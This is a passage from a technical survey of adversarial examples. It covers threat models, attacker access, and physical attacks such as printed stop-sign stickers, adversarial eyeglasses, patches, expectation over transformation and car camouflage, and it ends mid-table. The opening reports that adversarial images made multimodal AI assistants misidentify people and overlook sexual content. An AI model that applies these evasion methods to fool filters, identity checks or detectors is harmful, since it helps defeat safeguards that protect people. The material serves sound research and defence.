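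Attackers have a better reason to hide their changes now that people ask AI assistants whether a news photograph is real or which of several products to buy. A user who sees an ordinary picture has no reason to distrust the answer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images so that the assistant would respond to something other than what the user saw. They ran PGD on public CLIP models, and the images transferred to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make assistants misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

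This is a real case in which a visible change could ruin the attack, though it does not exactly match the standard rules. The attacker chooses the picture, and the user usually has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look ordinary. This "non-suspicious" condition is weaker than being indistinguishable from a given image. Zhang and colleagues note that when the aim is to get forbidden content past a filter, viewers should be able to recognise the content, so that attack only has to preserve it.

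### The norm ball as a test of what a model has learned

Small perturbations can be worth studying even if no attacker would use them, because they let researchers test a model on a vast number of new images without having to label them. The set of all images within a distance ε of an image x is called a norm ball. If ε is small enough that no change of that size alters the right answer, every image in the ball has the same label as x, and the model is wrong if it gives any of them a different label.

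Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for such tests besides security: to measure how far models still are from human perception and to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas an attack searches for the failure directly.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, disagreed with the suggestion in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that a classifier with more mistakes across the space of inputs should be easier to attack. He thought security depends on how easily an attacker can find a mistake, repeat it and use it against other models. FGSM errors are an extremely small share of all possible images, yet an attacker can find them with one gradient step. He also thought that assuming attackers are never present is as unrealistic as assuming they always are. In one comparison of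 defences, a model with lower ordinary accuracy was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

The norm ball has been less useful as a step towards wider robustness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would also work against other attacks. The best solutions trained directly on the measure and did not seem to generalise.

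Carlini and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model which fails inside the norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This is true if the attacker can produce every input in the ball, since he can then exploit any failure there. The boxing pirate can do this because he can make small changes as well as large ones. Someone with a printed sticker or a loan application can produce few of the inputs in the ball, so a failure there may be of no use to him. He can also produce inputs far outside the ball, so a model that passes the test may still be vulnerable to him.

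### Knowledge of the model

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace, such as freshly drawn random numbers. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Vassilev and colleagues likewise treat white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests, and call black-box attacks the most practical kind.

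In practice, outsiders seldom have white-box access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both reach the model itself and submit inputs to it. Without the requirement to reach the model, the figure was 34.6%. On the number of queries allowed, access tended to be all or nothing:

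| Queries an outsider may make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 16% |

Most of the query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, more than many systems allow. Published success rates may also overstate how well these attacks work in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but found the attacks less effective against real cloud services.

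A transfer attack avoids the query limit but needs a good substitute model. Zhang and colleagues used public vision models as effective substitutes in attacks on commercial assistants. Good substitutes are harder to find in other fields. Network intrusion detectors, for example, are not built for outsiders to query, and their input features are closely linked, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out.

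### One wrong output

A model is usually one part of a larger system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the first ones block bulk activity, including the repeated queries of a black-box attack. The verdict is also delayed, which makes it harder for the spammer to learn which change worked.

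People may also catch the error. Gilmer and colleagues consider an altered number plate that a traffic camera misreads, and a cheque that a machine reads as a larger sum. A driver who is wrongly fined can contest the fine, and a bank teller can compare the cheque with the payment. In both cases the model makes the mistake the attacker wanted, but the attacker may gain nothing. System-level success is a separate measure of whether the whole system does what the attacker wants.

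### How real attackers evade models

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. There were 9,000 for July 2022 according to the researchers' talk, but 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In the 100 evasive pages they examined, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

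This sample excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, so it could not have revealed the most successful attacks. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and reviewed 6,000 misses by hand. For three of the four detectors that rely on logos, between 55.5% and 76.0% of the misses involved visible differences, such as a missing logo, new colours or added text. For the fourth, the share was 35.1%.

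Some of these differences may be accidental. Outdated logos caused up to 19.4% of a detector's misses, and a phisher may have copied an old page. In other cases the logo looked right but its similarity score fell below the detector's threshold, which Ji and colleagues suggest could be a sign of subtler manipulation. A low score is weak evidence of manipulation, because when a detector locates the logo correctly, it normally misses the page only if the score is below the threshold.

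Fraud and content moderation show a similar pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In a Google study, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues describe people who overlay forbidden images with other pictures or patterns. The researchers consider such drastic changes a more common threat than changes within a small norm.

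The attacker's effort is a likely reason. Researchers usually measure it in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence doesn't prove that real attackers never compute gradients, and the talk by Apruzzese and colleagues ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Incident databases may miss successful attacks that stay hidden. Attackers can also search for weaknesses without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2024, and the relative difficulty of different attacks may have changed since then. Zhang and colleagues needed only public models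 and a technique that is about ten years old.

### The assumptions for other kinds of input

The table applies the six assumptions to five kinds of input, for an attacker who has not broken into the computer itself. A state vector is a list of values an agent observes, such as joint angles and velocities. The entries for state vectors and game positions are based on how such systems work, because the studies of real attackers above do not cover them.

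| Assumption | Digital image | Printed object | Data record | State vector | Game position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the input directly | Yes, if he supplies the file | No, a camera produces the numbers | Partly, he supplies some of the fields | Only by tampering with sensors or their signals | No, he can only make legal moves |
| Sets each value independently | Yes | No, he controls only a surface | No, some fields depend on others | Rarely, physics links positions and speeds | No, the rules limit the combinations |
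| Starts from a fixed input | Sometimes, but he can often choose the image | Partly, the object is fixed but the view changes | Sometimes, but he may write a new record | No, the state changes at every step | No, both players keep changing the position |
| Must stay within a small norm | Rarely | Rarely, visible marks may be acceptable | Rarely, and the fields share no natural scale | Sometimes, if large errors would raise an alarm | No, the rules set the limit |
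| Knows the model or a close substitute | Often, through public models | Often, through public models | Less often | Only if the controller or a similar one is available | Often, for games with public programs |
| Needs only one wrong output | Often, as with an upload filter | Rarely, if a moving camera takes many frames | Often, unless later checks catch it | Rarely, the next action may correct it | Sometimes, one bad move can lose the game |

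## How adversarial objects are made to survive a camera

When a camera photographs an attacker's printed pattern, printing, lighting, optics and software each remove part of the pattern before it reaches the classifier. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether enough of it could survive to fool the classifier. The patterns that did survive were no longer invisible to people.

### From the file to the classifier

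Printing distorts a perturbation before the camera captures it, because a printer can produce only some of the colours a file can contain and reproduces even those inexactly. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) found that a perturbation spread over a whole face had to change each pixel by only 1.7 levels on average to fool face-recognition networks, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, about thirteen times as much. A perturbation may still work despite random errors of that size, because they largely cancel, but a consistent error, such as a shift of every red in the same direction, does not cancel.

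The printed pattern is then attached to an object. A pixel attack usually alters the background as well, but someone who tampers with a road sign cannot control the trees behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that the background also changes as the camera moves. Tilting or curving the object's surface stretches the pattern.

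Changes in lighting tend to undo fewer attacks than the distortions a camera adds. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, simulated some of these effects separately on 1,000 photographs, with perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with FGSM or a simple iterative version of it. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which stand in for the lens, the sensor and the phone's software, undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

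Finally, software resizes the picture to fit the network. The stop signs used by Eykholt and colleagues are 76 cm tall, and their classifiers read an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Even if the sign fills that image, each pixel averages a patch about 2.4 cm wide, so a checkerboard of 1 cm black and white squares would become nearly uniform grey. Distance has the same effect, because a faraway sign covers fewer pixels on the sensor. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) describe both resizing and distance as mixing colours and smoothing away fine patterns.

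### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues also tested the whole chain at once. They printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out each picture and gave it to the network Inception v3. They did not try to adapt the perturbations to the camera. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen images, with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value. The last column gives the destruction rate, their term for the share of successful alterations that stopped working after printing and photographing. An alteration was successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly, and it stopped working if the network then classified the photographed printout correctly.

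| Attack | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on altered photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

An iterative attack worked best on image files but worst on photographs, because iterative methods find perturbations that depend on exact pixel values, which the camera changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is cruder, moving every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, but its perturbations survive the camera better.

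A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept only images whose digital versions already fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, as a careful attacker might. This made FGSM much more effective on the photographs, where accuracy fell to 5.1%, but it made the attack aimed at the least likely class less effective, and accuracy rose to 87.5%. That attack apparently reached high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera destroys.

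Kurakin and colleagues showed that ordinary adversarial examples can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but only tested this under favorable conditions. They held a phone roughly straight in front of each page under normal indoor light. Markers in the corners of the page let software straighten the picture and return it to its original size, which removed most of the effect of viewpoint.

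### The objection from moving cameras

As a car approaches a sign, its camera sees the sign at many sizes. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this would defeat the attack. They altered 100 cropped pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. They allowed changes of up to 51 brightness levels to make the attack more likely to succeed.

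At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 m it detected 28% and 27%, which suggests the perturbation had stopped working, but this comparison is weak because YOLO missed most of the clean signs too.

In the same experiment, perturbations made against a traffic-sign classifier were coarser than those made against YOLO. The ones made with FGSM worked better from farther away, cutting detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. The test used only 30 signs, but it suggests the cause is that a pattern works best at the distance where the camera can resolve it.

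Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in all the others. A car that takes a majority vote over many frames would ignore such errors. The researchers asked whether anyone could build an example that is "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". If not, they thought, adversarial examples might have little practical effect.

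### Expectation over transformation

Within about a week, on 17 July, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) gave an answer. It confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label, "tabby cat". In an image 300 pixels wide, that zoom moves the edges by about a third of a pixel. But the post also presented images that kept fooling the classifier at many scales and angles. OpenAI made them by optimising each image against random rescalings instead of a single view.

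Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a set T of transformations that imitate the camera, such as rotations, changes of light and noise. He then looks for the altered input x′ that solves this problem:

maximise over x′: the average over t in T of [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

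Here x is the original input, t is one random transformation, and P(c | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class c after that transformation. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A pixel attack is the special case in which T contains only the transformation that changes nothing.

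The program cannot compute the average over all possible views, so it estimates it from a new batch of random views at each step. It computes the gradient with respect to the pattern for each view and averages the results. This also works for solid objects. For a fixed pose, each pixel in a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to those colours is easy to compute.

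Athalye and colleagues tested the method in three stages, with target classes chosen at random:

- **Flat images:** for 1,000 altered photographs, the classifier gave the target class in 96.4% of random simulated views.
- **Simulated objects:** for 200 combinations of a 3D model and a target class, the figure was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects.
- **Printed objects:** the researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10.

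For the printed objects, T included any rotation, lighting from half to double the normal strength, and errors in each colour channel to allow for the 3D printer's inaccurate colours. These simulations were crude, but the objects were still misclassified when photographed under real lights.

Two objects are a small sample, and the results only partly answer the question Lu and colleagues raised. The simulated camera distance varied by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues tripled it. The turtle also fooled a classifier, which, unlike a detector, does not have to find the object first. Still, the turtle showed that changes in angle and lighting do not by themselves defeat an attack.

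### Why averaging makes patterns large and coarse

The 784-pixel linear classifier from the earlier sections illustrates how averaging over views affects a pattern. An attacker could move its score by 3.92 by changing each pixel by 0.05 to match the sign of its weight.

Suppose the camera shifts the picture sideways by one pixel. If the weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, every change now falls on a weight of the opposite sign, and the score moves by −3.92. If the signs stay the same over runs of 28 pixels, only one change in 28 does, and the score still moves by 3.64.

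An attacker who doesn't know the shift in advance must choose the pattern that works best on average. For a linear classifier, averaging the score over shifts is the same as computing it with blurred weights. Blurring removes detail finer than the range of shifts and leaves broad regions, so the best pattern is coarse. It also makes the weights smaller. If they shrink to a tenth of their size, the attacker needs plainly visible changes of 0.5, instead of 0.05, to move the score as far.

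Neural networks are not linear, but experiments with them fit this account. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Measured by visible colour difference, their simulated objects needed about a hundred times as much change per pixel, on average, as their flat images. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the range of views may not explain the whole gap.

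Robust patterns may also work by a different mechanism from tiny perturbations. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, it often labelled it a "revolver" or "holster", which suggests that the pattern contained features of firearms in general. Lu and colleagues later proposed that tiny perturbations succeed by adding up many small numerical effects, while obvious ones succeed because the network recognises a pattern in them. The experiments on detectors described below give this hypothesis some support.

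### Stop signs and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues returned to road signs in 2017, using real, full-size ones. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged the loss over many views, but they included photographs of the signs taken at different distances and angles, in case simulation missed some physical effect. They used a mask to confine the changes to chosen parts of the sign.

They tested the signs on two classifiers they had trained, first from up to fifteen combinations of distance and angle and then in video from a car driving at up to 20 mph. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier output the chosen speed limit and had correctly classified a clean sign from the same position.

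| Change to the stop sign | Classifier trained on | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over frames would not correct an error that appears in 85% of them, so the July objection failed for these classifiers, though it still held for detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

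Lu and colleagues argued that cropping explained the difference. Eykholt and colleagues had cut each sign out of the frame by hand before classifying it. A close crop, resized to a standard size, removes most of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its bounding boxes are seldom accurate, so the pattern's position inside the box varies. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings.

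Cropping explains only part of the classifier result. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the sticker test with partly random crops, the success rate fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The US classifier still gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%.

By December the critics had built physical signs that could fool a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to optimise a single pattern against Faster R-CNN. They minimised the detector's highest "stop sign" score in each frame, averaged over all the frames. They made three patterns, inserted them into video digitally, and then printed them and filmed them on a real sign, with a smaller, unaltered sign nearby for comparison.

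| Pattern | Detected when inserted digitally | Detected when printed | Unaltered sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change, no penalty on size | 1 of 110 frames | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Large change, with a penalty on size | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme change, after many more steps | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the most extreme one clearly worked in print, and how well it worked depended on the scene. Against trees, the detector found the printed sign in 13 of 77 frames, compared with 71 of 77 for the unaltered sign. Against the sky, it found the printed sign in about half the frames, and in 48 of 51 when the camera was close. The comparison probably understates the effect somewhat, because a smaller sign is harder to detect.

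The same researchers shrank each frame to half its resolution and then enlarged it again. This restored detection in all ten images where a small perturbation had been fitted to a single picture. For the first multi-view pattern, it raised detection only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames, as expected if the averaging had already removed the detail that resizing destroys.

Lu and colleagues had little success with patterns confined to a small region of the sign. But later that month, in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) showed stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO in almost every frame of a video. YOLO detected the sign only from three or four feet away, too late for a car to stop. They gave no success rates, but said that fooling detectors required simulating a wider range of conditions than fooling classifiers. Their follow-up,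 *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), confirmed that the original classifier stickers were not enough to fool detectors, and added stickers that make a detector find a stop sign where none exists.

### From invisible to merely unexplained

An attacker who can't hide a pattern can still try to give it an innocent explanation. Sharif and colleagues took this approach in 2016, before the dispute over stop signs. They wanted "inconspicuous" attacks, meaning that people either do not notice the change or find it natural. They printed patterns on the front of thick eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of a face image. A person can wear odd glasses without seeming to attack anything, and can plausibly blame the software if it fails.

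The method looks for one pattern that works on a whole set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and rotating the frames slightly at each step. It also adds two penalties. One is on total variation, which compares each pixel r with its neighbours to the side and below:

TV(r) = sum over all pixels of √[ (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² ]

One penalty is lower when colours change gradually. Smoothness helps the attacker because a camera captures smooth patterns better and people find them more natural. The other penalty is on colours far from any that the printer can produce.

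Three of the researchers wore the glasses indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. When they only tried to avoid being recognised, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of photographs. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, succeeding in 16% to 100%. One of the men passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.9% of his photographs, but in only 48.5% when a match also had to meet a minimum confidence.

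The 80% figure is for larger frames. With normal-sized frames, that researcher never escaped recognition by one of the networks, perhaps because he was the only person who wore glasses in its training photographs. Frames covering 10% of the image solved the problem but were easier to notice.

Real road signs often carry stickers and paint, which drivers ignore, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask to look like graffiti and hoped to hide the attack "in the human psyche". Anyone can see the stickers, but the attack relies on nobody asking why they are there. Gilmer and colleagues called the signs "far from subtle" and noted that they fit the standard rules only if one measures a perturbation's size by the number of altered pixels, the L0 norm.

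*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) uses a conspicuous, brightly patterned sticker that replaces part of the scene, with no limit on how much it changes the pixels it covers. The researchers optimised the sticker over random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes, so the attacker does not need to know what else will be in view. In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence.

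A photograph may show several things, but the classifier must name one, so it learns to pick the most prominent. The patch exploits this by giving the network stronger evidence of a toaster than a real toaster does. A picture of a real toaster, inserted at the same size, worked much less well. Brown and colleagues also disguised versions of the patch with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, and these kept much of their effect. They suggested that even an undisguised patch might escape suspicion, because people could take it for art and many systems have nobody checking the images.

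### What the physical attacks kept and gave up

All these methods still search for a pattern using gradients from a model whose parameters the attacker knows. The main addition is a simulation of the camera between the pattern and the model, or a set of real photographs in its place.

Adversarial objects made for a camera still exploit weaknesses that models share, though less reliably. Brown and colleagues optimised patches on four ImageNet networks, and large enough patches also fooled a fifth. A printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled much of the picture. The multi-view patterns that Lu and colleagues made for Faster R-CNN often fooled YOLO when inserted digitally, especially against a background of trees, while small perturbations fitted to one image did not. Evtimov and colleagues' stickers for YOLO also worked on Faster R-CNN, but less well.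 These tests change the camera conditions and the model together, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from each.

The attackers gave up keeping the perturbation's norm small. Several methods still penalise the size of the change, but only as one aim among others, and in the December experiments that penalty altered the pattern without making it small. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on stop-sign detection, describes its perturbations as "overt" and says people would probably notice them but still recognise the sign. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), gives two reasons why such changes are noticeable: the camera must be able to capture them, and road signs are so plain that any addition stands out.

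An attacker can avoid leaving a visible mark on the object by altering the camera instead. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a sticker with a pattern of dots on the lens, where it affects everything in view and is hard to notice in the picture. Unlike tampering with a road sign, this attack requires access to the camera.

Most defences are also not trained to resist larger patterns. Brown and colleagues warned that training against small changes might even push attackers towards large, visible ones, because small ones would no longer work.

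## How much of the effect survives outside the computer

In three recent studies that tested the same patterns on a computer and as physical objects, the patterns lost between about a tenth and more than three-quarters of their effect outside the computer, but the set-ups differed a lot. Gupta and colleagues, whose program paints thin rectangles over a picture, used a phone to photograph pictures altered by their program and by IMPACT, a rival attack that uses irregular patches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed a camouflage for a whole car in a driving simulator and then applied it to a 1:18 scale model. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, printed stickers for five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, and measured two detectors' confidence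 that each object was present.

| Study | Attack | Measure | On the computer | As an object or photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Thin rectangles | Success rate | 99% | 46% |
| Gupta and colleagues | IMPACT | Success rate | 85% | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues | Camouflage, against the detectors used to design it | Success rate | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Camouflage, against convolutional detectors | Success rate | 82.1% | 72.8% |
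| Liu and colleagues | Camouflage, against transformer detectors | Success rate | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Biton and colleagues | Stickers | Fall in average confidence | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The thin rectangles beat IMPACT as image files but did worse in photographs, perhaps because a camera blurs thin strokes more than broad patches. Gupta and colleagues call the test preliminary. They held the phone 20 cm away with no tilt and do not say how many pictures they used. If they used a hundred, a gap of six points could easily be chance. They also give no error rate for photographs of unaltered pictures, so the camera alone may have caused some of the errors.

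The camouflage lost the least effect outside the computer, about ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues optimised it with a renderer that simulates how light reflects off a surface, using many distances, angles and kinds of light. It also covers the whole car, so part of it is visible from every side. They attribute the loss mainly to differences between the simulator's scenes and the real ones. They count a success whenever a detector's confidence falls below 50%, but don't report how often this happens with the plain model car, which a detector might also sometimes fail to recognise.

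The stickers lost most of their effect when printed. Average confidence was 0.97 for the plain objects, 0.66 with patches added digitally and 0.90 with the same patches printed. Biton and colleagues used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, yet 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and the camera's view of the prints. That percentage means little by itself, because two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78.26% of their pixels. The largest difference at any pixel, a more informative measure, averaged 221 brightness levels for the prints and 75 for the repeated photographs.

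Biton and colleagues then projected a patch onto the object instead of printing it. They photographed the result, adjusted the patch and repeated the process, using a real camera in place of a simulation. In one demonstration, the detector Faster R-CNN recognised a cup with full confidence despite a printed patch, but missed it under a projected one. This suggests that patches lose much of their effect because they are designed for the wrong conditions. But the projected patches changed the picture more than the printed ones did, which may explain part of their advantage. The method requires a stationary object, a suitable surface and a clear line of sight for the projector.

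### What pasted patches get wrong

The digital half of these comparisons is often unrealistic too. Researchers commonly stretch and rotate a flat patch and paste it into a picture, which can leave it readable from angles at which a real patch would be a thin sliver. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured the error this causes. They attached printed patches meant to make an image classifier give one particular wrong answer to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each object from different positions.

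They also made two predictions for each photograph. One used a pasted patch. For the other, they built a three-dimensional model of the scene from ordinary photographs, attached the patch to the object's surface in the model, and rendered the view from the same camera position. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
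|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
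| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch is only six points off on average because large errors cancel. It underestimates the attack's success from straight ahead and badly overestimates it from close up at a steep angle, where the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene agrees with the photographs to 99.3%, but this figure also compares overall averages, so it doesn't show the overestimates beyond 3 m. Because of those overestimates, they base their main conclusions on shorter distances. The real patches did best at steep angles from 1 to 3 m, which would be odd if angle alone decided the outcome. This may be because different objects dominate different rows.

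After this check, Yuan and Zhang rendered patches in 87 other real scenes. A patch designed from one viewpoint worked mainly near that viewpoint, and its effect faded even faster in driving scenes. Expectation over transformation widened the range, but only when the simulated changes included geometric ones such as rotation and perspective. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression hardly worked anywhere. Penalising unprintable colours also made little difference, but nobody printed the patches, so the test could not show the penalty's main benefit.

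Other benchmarks start from pictures of real scenes. Yuan and Zhang say that APRICOT, a 2020 dataset of physical attacks on object detectors, and REAP, a similar benchmark, provide valuable physical evidence that simulators lack. But each picture captures only one position, distance, background and kind of light. Testing the same patch throughout a car's approach would take many photographs and could be dangerous on a public road.

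Simulators can supply the missing views, but they have also had trouble pasting patterns onto objects. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the simulator draws a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and separate software then pastes the pattern over it. An error of a couple of pixels can change the pattern's appearance from frame to frame, and the pattern does not respond properly to light. ALLUDE instead makes the pattern part of the object's surface before rendering the scene.

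Phute and colleagues used it to test three published car camouflages (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA), one of their own, and a random, unoptimised pattern. The scores below are average precision for the detector DETR, where 1.00 means it found the car reliably and 0.00 means it never did. The first three columns use a fixed camera, and the last three use a moving camera at clear noon.

| Surface of the car | Clear noon | Night | Heavy fog | Flyover | Tight orbit | Wide orbit |
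|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

At night every pattern hid the car completely, including the random one, so testing FCA alone at night could not have shown whether its design caused the effect. Under a moving camera, RAUCA was the only camouflage that clearly beat the random pattern. ALLUDE's own camouflage, which was perfect from the fixed camera, did slightly worse than the random pattern in two of the three moving views. The published camouflages were not designed against DETR, so their results reflect a change of model as well as a change of conditions.

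The type of object matters as well. Phute and colleagues ran 100 attacks on ten kinds of object and discarded 14 in which the detector missed even the unaltered object. The remaining attacks fooled the detector on all eight traffic lights and eight of ten buses, but on only one of ten pedestrians and no fire hydrants. One explanation they offer is that detectors recognise people and hydrants mainly by their outline, which a surface pattern cannot change. They optimised each pattern under the same conditions in which they tested it, so a fixed paint job would succeed less often. All of ALLUDE's results come from simulation.

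### Controls of equal size

A patch can also cause errors only by covering part of an object. To find out how much the optimised pattern adds, Zhu and colleagues ran digital tests with ordinary patches of the same size in the same place. Grey, white and random-noise patches left the detector YOLOv5 with a mean average precision of 54% to 60% on one set of photographs, while the optimised patch reduced it to 24%, so the pattern clearly mattered. They also describe high success rates for printed patches, but give example pictures rather than numbers.

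Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, applied equal-size controls more thoroughly. They simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs, seen from a drone overhead, in 2,534 views of three vehicles. Some models were detectors, and others were segmentation models, which outline each vehicle by labeling every pixel. An attack counted as a success only if the model located the vehicle without the decal but not with it. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size.

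| Model | Type | Optimised decal | Ordinary marking | Difference in points |
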